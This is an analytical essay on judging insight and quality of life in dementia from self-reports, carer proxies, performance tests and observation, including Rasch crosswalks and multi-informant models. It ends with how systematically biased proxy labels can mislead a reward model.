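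These methods agree only in part. In their 2018 study of 27 patients, Tondelli and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between the AQ-D and the clinician's rating. Only one of five test-based scores correlated significantly with the AQ-D, and none did with the clinician's rating. A sample of 27 could easily miss moderate correlations, but Tondelli and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Hannesdottir and Morris's earlier study of 92 patients. Hannesdottir and Morris concluded that tests capture a patient's judgment in the moment, while the other two methods capture longer-term awareness. The AQ-D and the clinician's rating may also agree because both include the same carer's opinion, since the clinician interviews the carer too.

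A single insight score can also hide differences between the abilities being rated. *Awareness of social functioning in people with dementia*, a study of 108 people, reports that about half agreed with their relatives on how much time they spent with other people, and the rest were about as likely to give a lower figure as a higher one. They more often rated themselves higher than their relatives did on communication and sensitivity to others. Poor awareness was not associated with more severe dementia. A person could therefore judge their time with others accurately but overrate their sensitivity to them, although the evidence of overrating again relies on the relative being right.

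### How the carer's bias enters the insight score

Let T be the patient's true level of difficulty on the AQ-D. The carer reports T + b_c and the patient reports T + b_p, where b_c and b_p are their respective errors. The insight score is the difference:

(T + b_c) − (T + b_p) = b_c − b_p

The true level of difficulty cancels out. The score measures the patient's error alone only if the carer makes none. Suppose that a father reports 25 points of difficulty in each of three families:

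| Carer | True difficulty | Father's report | Carer's report | Insight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Exhausted and gloomy | 30 | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| Protective | 50 | 25 | 30 | 5 |

The first two fathers are equally aware, but the second looks unaware because his carer is gloomy. The third misses half of his difficulties but looks aware because his carer plays them down. Negative scores are just as ambiguous. Nine of the 60 patients in Tondelli and colleagues' 2024 study reported far more difficulty than their carers did, which could mean the patients worried too much or their carers noticed too little.

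If stress affects carers' answers, the relatives of stressed carers should appear less aware. Martyr, Gamble and colleagues (2022), in *Predictors of Awareness of Functional Ability in People with Dementia*, found this pattern among 1,227 pairs of people with dementia and their carers in IDEAL, a large British study of people living with mild to moderate dementia. On an 11-item questionnaire about tasks such as shopping and managing money, scored from 0 to 33, people with dementia rated their own difficulty at 10.0 on average, while their carers rated it at 17.8. After adjustment for mood, memory, behavioural symptoms and other factors, each extra point on a 0-to-60 scale of carer stress widened the gap by 0.13 points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19). A 30-point difference in stress would widen it by about four points, or half the average gap.

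Poor insight might instead cause the stress, since a man who insists on driving is tiring to look after. Measuring awareness without the carer's input helps to separate these explanations. In *Does awareness of condition help people with mild-to-moderate dementia to live well?*, Alexander, Martyr and colleagues (2021) used answers from 917 people with dementia in the same IDEAL study. Researchers asked them about nine difficulties or changes typical of dementia, and the 83 who acknowledged none formed the low-awareness group. This measure of awareness was unrelated to carer stress. That points towards bias in the carers' ratings but doesn't settle the question, because a man can know that he has dementia and still overrate his ability to cook.

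The same ambiguity affects studies that follow people over time. Cacciamani and colleagues describe research in which anosognosia appeared to worsen because carers reported increasing difficulty while patients' own reports stayed level. If the patients were declining, their unchanged reports show a loss of insight. But *Trajectories of cognitive and perceived functional decline in people with dementia* found that in IDEAL, people's self-rated functioning fell over two years at about the same rate as their cognitive scores, while carers' ratings of functioning fell faster. Either everyday abilities decline faster than cognition or carers increasingly overstate the problems.

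The circularity matters most when researchers use a discrepancy score to explain why patients and proxies rate the patient's quality of life differently. A gloomy daughter will report more difficulties on the AQ-D and also rate her father's quality of life lower. The discrepancy score and the gap in quality-of-life ratings will then correlate, and poor insight will seem to explain the disagreement even if the father's insight is perfect.

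### Carers' reports compared with performance tests

Watching people carry out tasks gives an estimate of T that comes from neither rater. In *Awareness of functional ability in people with early-stage dementia*, Martyr and Clare (2017) gave 37 people a practical test of everyday abilities. On average, the people's self-ratings were closer to the test results than their carers' ratings, which significantly underestimated their abilities. Both sets of ratings correlated with the test results but not with each other. However, the people with dementia had an advantage because they rated themselves immediately before and after each part of the test.

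Bressan, Vale and Speciali (2007), in *The daily life of patients with dementia*, compared an examiner's ratings of 25 patients with their carers' ratings on the same ten-item questionnaire. The examiner watched the patients in a Brazilian hospital as they shopped with money and cheques, made coffee, prepared a salad and found their way along a corridor, while a colleague interviewed the carers. The examiner's scores averaged 16.0 out of 30, where 30 is the most impaired, and the carers' averaged 24.8. The examiner and carers agreed no better than chance on remembering appointments and medicines. The patients could use their appointment card as an aid, so they may have done better than they would at home.

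Camino, Khondoker and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of caregiver management styles to the discrepancy*, reported a British study of 64 pairs of carers and people with dementia, more than half of whom had severe dementia. Compared with the performance observers saw, 72% of carers rated the person's abilities lower, 17% rated them higher and 11% gave a matching rating. But the carers described what the person did at home, while the observers scored what the person could do. If a wife has taken over the cooking, she can truthfully report that her husband never cooks, even though he may still be able to make an omelette in front of an occupational therapist. Carers who more actively managed and assisted the person tended to give lower ratings relative to the observed performance, which fits this explanation.

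An American study, *Caregivers’ Judgments of the Functional Abilities of the Alzheimer’s Disease Patient* (Loewenstein, Argüelles and colleagues, 2001), found the opposite error. It tested 72 patients on practical tasks. Carers were very accurate about patients who passed, but overestimated those who failed at telling the time, recognising currency, making change or using cutlery. Some of this follows from dividing patients by their results, since a carer who always said "yes, he can" would be right about everyone who passed and wrong about everyone who failed. Even so, the study shows that carers don't always underestimate patients.

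A fixed correction for b_c therefore won't repair the AQ-D, because the size and even the sign of b_c vary between carers and tasks. Performance tests also have limits, because a person may perform differently in a tidy hospital kitchen than in their own.

### Awareness and self-rated quality of life

If poor insight greatly inflated self-ratings, less aware people should rate their lives much more highly. Woods, Nelis and colleagues (2014), in *What contributes to a good quality of life in early dementia?*, tested this in 101 people with early-stage dementia, using five measures of awareness. The table gives each measure's correlation with the self-rated QOL-AD. A positive correlation means that less aware people gave higher ratings, except on the interview scale, where it means that more aware people did.

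| Measure of awareness | Correlation with self-rated QOL-AD |
|---|---|
| Everyday abilities, patient against carer | 0.22 |
| Memory, patient against carer | 0.21 |
| Memory test, self-estimate against result | 0.16 |
| Social functioning, patient against carer | 0.11 |
| Overall awareness, rated from interviews | 0.06 |

Only the first two were statistically significant, although a sample of 101 people is too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.16 from one of 0.21. Depression correlated far more strongly with the ratings (−0.61), and Mini-Mental State Examination scores hardly correlated with them at all (0.02).

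Two biases could affect the carer-based correlations in opposite directions. A person who tends to answer cheerfully will rate both their memory and their life highly, which raises the correlation. Carer stress probably lowers it, because stressed carers' ratings make the person look less aware, and Woods and colleagues found that people with more stressed carers rated their own lives lower.

Alexander and colleagues found that the 83 people with low awareness averaged 41.0 on the QOL-AD, against 36.5 for everyone else, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Because the low-awareness group made up only 9% of the sample, this seemingly much larger effect is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.21, the same as the memory result in Woods and colleagues' study. In both studies, awareness is related to about 4% of the variation in self-ratings. It may matter a great deal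 for the few people who acknowledge no difficulties at all and very little for most others.

The low-awareness group also reported higher self-esteem, more optimism and better wellbeing. Since the same people answered all these questionnaires, some of the pattern may come from a general habit of saying that all is well. Measuring awareness from the person's own answers avoids the carer's bias but makes this habit harder to rule out.

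In Brazil, Nogueira, Belfort and colleagues (2025), in *Awareness of disease and Quality of Life of People with Alzheimer's Disease*, compared 32 people with preserved awareness, 88 with mildly impaired awareness and 59 with severely impaired or absent awareness. Quality of life was highest in the least aware group and lowest in the most aware. The least aware group also had more cognitive impairment and more behavioural and psychiatric symptoms, and were less able to carry out everyday activities. An earlier study of 174 people with Alzheimer's disease, summarised by Woods and colleagues, found that impaired awareness was associated with higher self-ratings only among people with moderate dementia. Insight may therefore affect ratings more as dementia advances, although these comparisons are between different people at one point in time.

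### Directly or through depression

Researchers disagree about how awareness and self-ratings are connected. Poor insight could raise a rating directly, as when a man marks his failing memory "good", which makes that part of his rating wrong. It could also raise the rating by improving his mood, because he isn't sad about losses he hasn't noticed and so enjoys life more. His rating would then accurately report how he feels, even though his good mood depends on a mistake.

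In Trigg and colleagues' study of 69 people, awareness of memory problems was the strongest predictor of self-rated quality of life, which seemed to support a direct effect. Woods and colleagues point out that the analysis left out self-reported depression. In their own data, the coefficient linking memory awareness to quality of life fell from 0.26 to −0.07 when they added depression. It fell to −0.03 when they instead added self-concept, the person's general view of themselves. Cacciamani and colleagues also conclude that depression is the main influence and that awareness lowers quality of life only indirectly.

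The result for everyday abilities is less clear than that conclusion suggests. Including depression in Woods and colleagues' final model reduced the coefficient from 0.20, which was statistically significant, to 0.15, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). Three-quarters of the association remained, so a direct effect is still quite possible.

The Brazilian results are harder to explain through mood. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the least aware group had the most severe depression and still reported the best quality of life. If poor insight raised ratings by protecting people from depression, that group should have been the least depressed. Alexander and colleagues found that pattern in Britain, where 8% of the low-awareness group had depressed mood compared with 31% of everyone else. In the Brazilian study, carers as well as patients completed questionnaires, so the depression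 scores may partly reflect what carers saw rather than what patients felt.

Depression could also come first. A depressed man may describe both his memory and his life in bleak terms, so awareness and low ratings could occur together without either causing the other. Martyr and colleagues suggest that depressed people may judge their abilities more realistically. But Cacciamani and colleagues cite a study by Oba and colleagues of people with mild cognitive impairment, a milder condition that can precede dementia, in which those without depressive symptoms judged their memory more accurately. Adjusting for depression gives the same numbers whether awareness leads to depression, which then lowers ratings, or depression causes both the awareness and the low ratings. The adjustment may also remove part of what researchers want to explain, because the QOL-AD asks about mood. Following the same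 people as their awareness changes would be more informative, especially if researchers recorded whether mood or the rating changed first.

### What a high self-rating may reflect

Suppose the father scores 41 on the QOL-AD, the average for Alexander and colleagues' low-awareness group. He may be answering at random, hold a false belief about his abilities, or have changed his standards, or his life may really feel good to him. The last three can be true at once.

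People who picked answers at random would average 2.5 on each of the 13 items, for a mean total of 32.5 with a standard deviation of about 4. A score of 41 would be unusual for one such person, and a group average of 41 would be practically impossible. The average self-rating of 33.2 in RightTimePlaceCare is close to the random average, but its standard deviation of 6.1 is too wide for random answers alone. Someone who answers "good" to every question isn't answering at random and would score 39. Only questions worded so that "good" answers contradict each other would reveal this pattern.

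The usual check for random answering is to ask the same questions again. Woods and colleagues report that the QOL-AD has good retest reliability over one week. This is stronger evidence for the total score than for any single answer, because errors on individual items partly cancel out in the total. If the total had a reliability of 0.8, for example, the standard formula for shortening a test would give a single item a reliability of about 0.24. The formula assumes that the items measure the same thing, and a firm everyday preference, such as tea over coffee, may be much steadier than that figure suggests. But a thumbs-up is a single item, so the questionnaire's reliability doesn't apply to it.

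Under the Bradley-Terry model, asking a rater to choose between the same two replies twice can indicate how noisy his choices are. Suppose one reply scores a point higher than the other and the rater has forgotten his first answer. He would make the same choice both times about 50% of the time at a rationality parameter of 0.1, about 61% at 1, and about 91% at 3. Memory loss could make this a cleaner test, since a healthy rater may just repeat the answer he remembers.

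Woods and colleagues recruited people who scored at least 18 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, and IDEAL required at least 15. The researchers chose these limits in advance, so they don't show the score below which people stop giving consistent answers. They do limit the findings to mild dementia and the upper part of the moderate range. Someone who scores 8 may or may not be able to state a steady preference, and asking them the same simple question on several days is a better guide than the score.

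**If the man has a false belief about his abilities**, his answers stay the same on retest, but he fails a practical test that he expected to pass. Asking him again straight afterwards is useful because, according to the petrified-self theory, he may admit the failure and then return to his old view within days. His high marks should also be mostly on items about ability. Memory is one of 13 items and can add at most three points, so a false belief about memory alone could not produce the low-awareness group's 4.5-point advantage. People in that group would also have to be wrong about other things, or feel better in general.

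A person whose standards have changed can describe their losses accurately and still call their life good. The high-awareness group in Alexander and colleagues' study shows this is possible. Its 103 members could name their diagnosis, attributed it to illness or changes in the brain, and expected to get worse, but they still averaged 35.3 on the QOL-AD. Judging by the spread of their scores, about one in six rated their lives at least as highly as the average person with low awareness. Impaired insight is unlikely to explain those ratings.

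To find out whether the man's standards have shifted, an interviewer can ask him who or what he is comparing himself with. Researchers studying other illnesses also ask people to re-rate their earlier life by today's standards, but that depends on memory. It may work better to have him rate the same short description of someone else's life repeatedly as his illness progresses. If his rating rises, his standards have probably changed.

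The best evidence that a high self-rating reflects a life that feels good is that such ratings agree with signs other than the person's own answers. In Woods and colleagues' study, people rated their lives higher when their carers saw less severe irritability (a correlation of −0.35), reported a better relationship with the person (0.22) and thought the person had a more positive self-view (0.40). Random answers, or a belief cut off from daily life, would not follow carers' observations in this way. These correlations are only moderate and describe a group, so for one man it also helps to watch whether he laughs, eats well and looks forward to visits, and whether his ratings fall after a bad week.

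Apathy makes these observations harder to interpret. Cacciamani and colleagues report that people with anosognosia tend to be less depressed but more apathetic, possibly because damage to the frontal lobes causes both conditions. A man who sits quietly all afternoon may be content or may have stopped wanting anything, so signs of pleasure support his high rating better than the absence of distress does.

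## Putting self-ratings and proxy ratings on one scale

A clinician can observe a man's mood and appetite before deciding how far to trust his self-rating, but researchers with thousands of ratings need a general rule. One option is a formula that puts a father's self-rating and his daughter's rating of him on one scale. The formula can translate between two questionnaires, but it can't show whether the father or the daughter is right without further evidence or an assumption.

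### What two ratings leave open

Let T be a person's true quality of life, S the self-report and P the proxy's rating:

S = T + a + error

P = T + b + error

Here a and b are the systematic biases of the person and the proxy. Subtracting the proxy's rating from the person's cancels T, as it did in the insight score, and leaves a − b on average. The data determine only this difference between the biases, because adding five points to both and subtracting five from T would leave the predicted ratings unchanged.

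In RightTimePlaceCare, self-ratings averaged 33.2 on the QOL-AD and proxy ratings 29.8. Every row of this table explains those averages perfectly:

| Assumption | True average | Bias of self-reports | Bias of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports are right | 33.2 | 0 | −3.4 |
| Proxies are right | 29.8 | +3.4 | 0 |
| Both err equally, in opposite directions | 31.5 | +1.7 | −1.7 |
| Both are far too cheerful | 25.0 | +8.2 | +4.8 |

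Interviewing another 10,000 pairs would measure the 3.4-point difference more precisely, but it would give no reason to prefer one row to another.

The pattern of answers across a questionnaire's items can show how much more biased one item is than another, but it can't show on its own how biased each item is. Psychometricians call this kind of bias differential item functioning, which means that two groups answer an item differently even when they have the same level of whatever it measures. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with five items, on which one group's answers are too high by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose an analyst wrongly takes the fifth item to be unbiased and uses it as the anchor, the item that fixes the common scale. The estimated biases become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, so the three unbiased items look biased, and the group's estimated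 average rises by 0.8. The model still predicts exactly the same answers, so no test of fit can reveal the mistake. Only the differences between items are secure, such as the 0.2 by which the fifth item's bias exceeds the fourth's in both versions.

An assumption about the items as a whole can replace the anchor. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) selects the solution with the smallest total bias across items from all those that fit equally well. If every item reflects the trait equally strongly, this gives the right answer whenever more than half of the items are unbiased. It recovers the original biases in the five-item example. But if three of the five items had been too high by 0.6, the rule would have classified those three as unbiased and the other two as biased.

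Item-level analysis of self-reports and proxy ratings can show that a proxy is unusually gloomy about one item, such as memory, but it can't detect a bias that affects every item equally. Suppose a daughter's low mood lowers all her answers about her father by the same amount. No item stands out, so the rule flags none of them and treats the whole difference between her ratings and his as a difference in quality of life, even though both are rating the same man.

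### How the DEMQOL crosswalk works

*Proxy reporting of health-related quality of life for people with dementia* (Smith, Hendriks and colleagues, 2020) presents a crosswalk, or conversion table, between the DEMQOL and its proxy version, built from the answers of 1,434 patients and 1,030 carers at 78 memory clinics in England. Interviewers asked the patients the questions, while the carers filled in the proxy version on their own.

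The method uses the Rasch model. For an item with two possible answers, the model is:

P(favourable answer) = σ(θ − d)

θ is the quality of life that a set of answers indicates, and d is how hard the item is to answer favourably. Both are measured in logits. The logistic function σ is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, with a person and an item in place of two replies. DEMQOL items have four answers, so the model estimates a threshold between each answer and the next. An item's location is the average of its thresholds. Of the items Smith and colleagues kept, the hardest to answer favourably was about wanting to do things but being unable to (1.04 logits). The easiest was the carers' item about worry over keeping clean (−1.64).

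Smith and colleagues first stacked the data, with the patient's and carer's answers in separate rows. The two versions have 44 different items, 15 of which appear in both. The researchers removed seven items about positive emotions because their earlier work had shown that these did not form a single scale with the rest. They also rescored eight items on which people had not used the four answer options in a consistent order.

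That left 37 items, 12 of them in both versions. The researchers used the patients' answers to those 12 as the anchor, to set the positions of the shared items on the scale. They then analysed the carers' answers using the same positions, which placed the carers' extra items, such as worry about using money, relative to the shared ones. Finally, they worked out the location in logits that corresponds to each total score on each version. The crosswalk matches totals that have the same location.

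A self-report score of 40 on the 23 remaining DEMQOL items and a proxy score of 50 on the 26 remaining proxy items both correspond to 0.866 logits, so a proxy score of 50 converts to a self-report score of 40. About half of the ten-point difference arises because the proxy version has more items, since scaling 40 up from 23 items to 26 gives 45. The rest presumably comes from the rescoring and the proxy version's mix of items, several of which are easy to answer favourably.

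A proxy score of 40 corresponds to 0.257 logits, much lower than the 0.866 logits for a self-rated score of 40. On a two-answer item located at zero, someone at 0.866 would answer favourably about 70% of the time and someone at 0.257 about 56% of the time. If a father's self-rating and his daughter's rating of him both total 40, her answers indicate a clearly lower quality of life for him than his own do.

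The crosswalk does not correct for an individual carer's bias. In the same example, it converts the daughter's 40 into a self-report well below 40, although her father has just given a self-report of exactly 40. As Smith and colleagues describe the method, no step compares the two rows of data from one pair. A carer who is gloomy about everything gets a lower position on the scale, and the crosswalk converts it into a correspondingly low self-report.

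Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can use the tables to estimate a missing self-report reliably. That would be true only if carers rated patients as the patients would rate themselves, and they don't report how closely the converted scores matched the patients' own. A researcher could measure the average gap that remains after conversion and subtract it. But this assumes that self-reports are unbiased, and it would barely reduce the disagreement within individual pairs, whose scores differ by many points in both directions.

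### How far the crosswalk can be trusted

The combined scale passed most of its statistical checks. The items fitted the Rasch model well overall, and the scale's reliability was 0.89, above the 0.7 that researchers usually accept. Estimates from the DEMQOL items and from the proxy items differed significantly for fewer than 1% of respondents. Smith and colleagues conclude that patients and carers are reporting on the same thing. However, the comparison of estimates seems a weak check. Each respondent answered only one version, so the two estimates for that respondent must overlap heavily in the 12 shared items.

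Three items functioned differently depending on who answered: feeling sad, worry about forgetting recent events, and worry about making decisions. Two of the three concern cognitive problems, so impaired insight is an obvious possible explanation, although the study does not report whether patients or carers gave the more favourable answers. How the researchers collected the answers could also matter, because a man may admit less sadness to an interviewer than his wife reports on paper.

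Smith and colleagues did not correct these items in the final scores because their earlier work had found that correcting such items barely changed the results. But that work analysed the two versions separately, so it almost certainly did not test the effect of differences between patients and carers.

Dropping the positive-emotion items narrows what the crosswalk measures. If a man worries about his memory but enjoys most of his days, his score reflects the worry and not the enjoyment. Smith and colleagues still regard the dropped items as important to quality of life and advise researchers to keep asking them.

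The data include few of the people who most need a proxy. Every patient was attending a memory clinic for the first time, and only about half later received a diagnosis of dementia. Among those with a usable cognitive score, 41% scored above the usual cut-off for suspected dementia. This was a reasonable group for a first attempt, because their self-reports were probably trustworthy. Smith and colleagues say they do not know whether the conversion works in severe dementia, or at what point patients and carers stop reporting on the same thing. They excluded people whose English was too limited for the questionnaire, and about 95% of both patients and carers were White British.

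This matters most when researchers follow people over several years and switch to a converted proxy score once self-report becomes impossible, as Smith and colleagues recommend. If a man's score drops in the year his daughter starts rating for him, he may have got worse, or she may rate his life lower than he would. Collecting both ratings for some time before the switch would help to tell these apart if the gap between them stayed stable, but it seems to widen as dementia progresses.

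The crosswalk is also specific to the kind of proxy who supplied its data, and 93% of these carers were spouses, partners, children or children-in-law. In *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia*, Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2019) collected 1,056 pairs of DEMQOL-Proxy ratings from staff and relatives in 86 English care homes and found a correlation of only 0.35. The median scores were close, at 104 for staff and 101 for relatives, but for many residents the converted self-report would depend heavily on who filled in the form. Using relatives where they exist and staff elsewhere would add another inconsistency between residents' scores. *Counting what counts*, a Canadian nursing-home study, reports that up to 35% of residents in some homes have no relative or friend to act as proxy, and argues that relatives' ratings are not automatically more accurate.

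### Whose answers set the standard

Smith and colleagues could have anchored the scale to the carers' answers rather than the patients'. This would have changed little for items that work the same way for both groups, but for the three that don't, the anchor determines whose answers count as normal. Carers appear to answer the question about forgetting unusually when the patients' answers are the anchor, and patients would appear to do so if the carers' answers were. The data fit either description, since they show that the two groups differ on that item relative to the others.

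The reasons for preferring the patients' answers come from outside the data. Smith and colleagues wanted to keep the person with dementia central even when somebody else fills in the form, and they were confident in self-reports from people with mild or moderate dementia. Also, if quality of life means the person's own perception, a sincere and considered self-report is close to being a direct statement of it, so *a* = 0 holds almost by definition.

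That argument doesn't apply to every question. Whether the father can manage his medicines doesn't depend on his perception, so a scale anchored to his own answers would build any lack of insight into the standard. His daughter's answers would be no better as an anchor, because carers overestimate and underestimate abilities too. Before choosing an anchor, a researcher has to decide what T stands for. Two people could agree on every number in the DEMQOL data and still choose different anchors because one cares about how patients feel and the other about how well they cope.

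### Disagreement as information

Psychologists who study children's mental health find a similar gap between reports from parents, teachers and the children themselves, and some think it is worth keeping rather than removing. The average correlation between such reports was 0.28 in a review of 119 studies published between 1960 and 1986, and 0.28 again in a review of 341 later studies. De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* that much of the disagreement arises because children behave differently in different places and each adult sees them in only some of those places.

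Their framework, the Operations Triad Model, sorts reports by why they agree or disagree. In Converging Operations, the reports lead to the same conclusion. In Diverging Operations, they differ because the behaviour itself differs between settings. In Compensating Operations, they differ because of a flaw in a rater or a questionnaire. An earlier study by De Los Reyes and others found clear cases of Diverging Operations by observing young children directly. When a parent reported disruptive behaviour and the teacher did not, the child usually misbehaved with the parent but not with other adults. Averaging the two reports would have made the child look mildly disruptive everywhere.

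Other evidence for this view is weaker. In one hospital study, teenagers whose parents reported serious emotional problems that the teenagers themselves did not report were more likely to receive regular antipsychotic drugs and to spend time in locked seclusion. De Los Reyes and colleagues take this as a sign that the disagreement was informative. But staff may have acted on what the parents told them, so the treatment could reflect the parents' account even if that account was wrong.

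De Los Reyes and colleagues call for a moratorium on using tests of measurement invariance to study disagreement between informants. These tests check whether items work the same way for different groups, as Smith and colleagues did for patients and carers. De Los Reyes and colleagues argue that the tests make sense only where the difference between groups is irrelevant to what the questionnaire measures. For example, an exam question that favours one sex is a bad question. But if parents and teachers answer a question about fidgeting differently because children fidget more at school, an analyst who deletes the question discards the difference that the two reports were meant to detect.

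The warning about deleting items is sound, but the moratorium goes too far. De Los Reyes and colleagues concede that some disagreement may still reflect rater bias, and an analyst can use the tests to find the items on which informants differ without deleting any of them. In the DEMQOL data, the tests flagged sadness, forgetting and decisions, which are sensible items to examine more closely.

How well the argument applies to dementia depends on what the raters are asked. A man may be lively at a day centre and silent at home, so a nurse and a daughter who disagree about his mood could both be right, but whether he took Tuesday's tablets has only one answer. Impaired insight is also a specific reason to doubt some self-reports of ability, and it has no close equivalent in most teenagers.

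### The Satellite Model

In 2003, the psychiatric researcher Helena Kraemer and colleagues proposed a way to extract any information contained in disagreement between informants. Their Satellite Model calls for informants who differ in a planned way, both in the setting where they see the person and in whether they describe themselves or someone else. The analogy is with satellite navigation. A receiver can't work out its position from several satellites in the same part of the sky, and two parents who see a child only at home similarly add little to each other's reports.

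In *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health*, Charamut, Racz and colleagues (2022) tested the model with 134 adolescents aged 14 or 15. Each adolescent and a parent completed six questionnaires on social anxiety, depression and related problems. The adolescents also took part in staged conversations with young-looking research staff who played unfamiliar teenagers. Untrained observers watched the recordings and filled in the same questionnaires. Parents therefore gave an outside view of the adolescents at home, observers gave an outside view of them elsewhere, and the adolescents described themselves across both settings.

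For each questionnaire, the researchers applied principal components analysis, which finds weighted combinations of the three reports that are uncorrelated with one another. For anxiety in social interactions, each report was related to the three components as follows:

| Component | Adolescent | Parent | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Context | −0.15 | −0.49 | 0.71 |
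| Perspective | −0.59 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

The trait score is high when all three informants report a lot of anxiety. The context score is high when the observer reports more anxiety than the parent does, and the perspective score is high when the parent and observer report more than the adolescent does.

The figures had the same signs on all six questionnaires, apart from small fluctuations in the adolescents' near-zero figures for context. This consistency is less impressive than it sounds because three reports always yield three components, and once the first resembles an average of all the informants, the other two have to be contrasts between them. Charamut and colleagues warn that naming a component doesn't show what it measures, so they compared the scores with other evidence.

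Trained raters who watched the same staged conversations gave higher anxiety ratings to adolescents with higher trait scores (a correlation of 0.51) and higher context scores (0.24), but their ratings were almost unrelated to the perspective score (0.02). Parents reported more conflict at home when the context score leaned towards the parent's report (−0.27) and when other people reported more problems than the adolescent did (0.25). Adolescents' ratings of their own tension at rest correlated with the trait score (0.38) and with a perspective score that leaned towards self-report (−0.27). Charamut and colleagues had predicted most of these results, but not the link between resting tension and the trait score.

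Some of these links could reflect bias. The parents who reported conflict had also filled in the questionnaires, so a parent who sees everything negatively would produce the same correlation with the perspective score. The trained raters were independent of the families but had watched the same behaviour as the untrained observers, whose reports dominate the context score. Averaging the reports would have lost predictive information, but the results don't show how much of that information came from real differences between settings and how much from raters' habits.

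The model also leaves a and b undetermined. Principal components analysis, as Charamut and colleagues used it, sets each informant's average to zero, which removes any constant bias before the analysis begins. On the same anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 80, observers' ratings averaged 42, compared with 28 for adolescents and 27 for parents. The three components don't show whether strangers exaggerate anxiety or families have stopped noticing it.

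A version for dementia might combine reports from the father, his daughter and a day-centre nurse. If the nurse and the daughter both reported low spirits while he reported contentment, the difference would be between his own perspective and an observer's. If only the daughter reported low spirits, it would be worth finding out what happens at home. This approach is an analogy with research on teenagers and would need testing in dementia.

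### Observation as a third source

Adding an observer's score on the same scale, O = T + c + error, introduces a third bias, c. The data now fix a − b and a − c, but they don't determine T unless c is known, so the observer's score helps only if there is independent reason to trust it. Suppose observers had given the people in RightTimePlaceCare an average of 31. If the observers were unbiased, self-reports would be 2.2 points too high and proxy ratings 1.2 points too low. If the observers were themselves two points too low, self-reports would be only 0.2 points too high and proxy ratings 3.2 points too low.

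QUALIDEM, a Dutch questionnaire for care homes, is a widely used candidate. Staff record how often a resident showed certain behaviours over the past week, from "never" to "frequently". The main version has 37 items in nine groups, including positive affect, restlessness, social isolation and feeling at home, and an 18-item version is for people with very severe dementia. Items such as "cries" or "has a smile around the mouth" require less guesswork than a question about how worried someone has been. QUALIDEM can be used with people who can no longer answer questions, and it includes the positive emotions that the DEMQOL crosswalk leaves out.

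Even so, early studies found that staff rating the same resident did not agree well enough. Dichter (2015), in *Inter-rater Reliability of the Qol-measure QUALIDEM*, therefore developed a guide from interviews with nurses and had four staff members rate each resident independently. According to *Inter-rating reliability of the Swiss easy-read integrated palliative care outcome scale*, reliability for very severe dementia then ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 across the groups of items. The least reliable items were about emotions and social contact, so a third source would be most useful there.

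QUALIDEM scores also depend on who does the rating. For *Quality of life ratings in dementia care*, Gräske, Meyer and Wolf-Ostermann (2014) asked 88 nurses in Berlin to rate every resident with dementia on their wards. The nurses made 1,482 ratings of 133 residents, or about 11 per resident. On a scale from 0 to 100, a nurse's rating was 1.4 points higher for each extra point of the nurse's own life satisfaction, so the ratings of two nurses one standard deviation apart in life satisfaction would differ by about nine points. Ratings of positive affect were 13 points higher when nurses made them before a shift rather than after it, although the margin of error was wide.

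Because many nurses rated the same residents, this is better evidence of projection than most studies of single pairs offer. But a pleasant ward might make nurses happier and also be good for residents, in which case the nurses' higher ratings would be accurate. The findings on burnout are confusing because Gräske and colleagues write that less burdened nurses gave higher ratings, but several of their coefficients for emotional exhaustion suggest the opposite.

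The questionnaire's structure may also change in translation. In *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents' quality of life*, Towers, Rand and colleagues (2025) tried the English version in a study of 748 care-home residents. They found six groups of items instead of the original nine and concluded that the English version needs more research.

Trained observers who don't provide the care should be less affected by exhaustion or affection, but they are still judging someone else's experience. *A comparison of three methods of measuring dementia-specific quality of life* (Edelman, Fulton and colleagues, 2005) compared ratings by residents, staff and trained observers for 172 people with dementia. Staff and observers agreed moderately well in both nursing facilities and assisted living. Residents' own ratings agreed moderately with the other two only in assisted living. A study of 421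 residents, *Evaluating the quality of life of long-term care residents with dementia* (2005), found that proxy measures correlated best with one another, less well with observational measures and least well with residents' own reports.

Staff and observers both rely on visible behaviour, so they will tend to miss the same things, and their agreement does not prove the residents wrong. A man who sits quietly with his eyes closed may look withdrawn to a nurse, a relative and a trained observer while he is enjoying the radio. Their three ratings would agree closely, and a rule that sided with the majority would override his. The same problem arises when developers weight AI raters by how well they agree with one another.

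Observation therefore helps most when behaviour is closely tied to what is being measured. Counting the tablets left in a pill organiser is a nearly unbiased measure of whether a man took them, and it could show how far he and his daughter each misjudge that. Tears are good evidence of distress. For contentment, observation is only a check on the self-report, and researchers should try to get that report before turning to substitutes. Towers and colleagues also asked care homes for a single overall rating of each resident's quality of life, and received ratings for 613 residents. Of these residents, 15% answered alone and 57% answered with help, such as staff reading the question aloud or talking it through. Staff answered without the resident in only 28% of cases. Some helpers will have influenced the answers, but most of these residents could take part in rating their own lives.

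## What a reward model learns from systematically biased labels

Although many people with dementia can rate their own experience, a developer who gathered feedback in care homes would probably receive more labels from proxies, such as relatives and staff, than from residents. If the developer fits one reward model to all the labels, random errors by the proxies will increase the number of labels needed to learn what residents prefer. But if the proxies share an error, the model may learn the opposite of what residents prefer, however many labels it is trained on.

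### Noise and bias compared

An assistant gives a man two replies about how to spend Saturday afternoon. Reply A recommends his singing group, and reply B recommends a quiet afternoon at home. The developer wants to know which the man would enjoy more, so his preference is the standard. Suppose A scores one point higher than B for him. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality parameter (β) of 1, he picks A 73% of the time.

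His proxies overestimate how much outings tire him, which lowers their rating of A by two points relative to B. As a result, they see A as one point worse than B and pick it only 27% of the time.

If people like him supply 30% of the labels and proxies supply 70%, the share of labels favouring A is:

0.3 × 0.731 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.408

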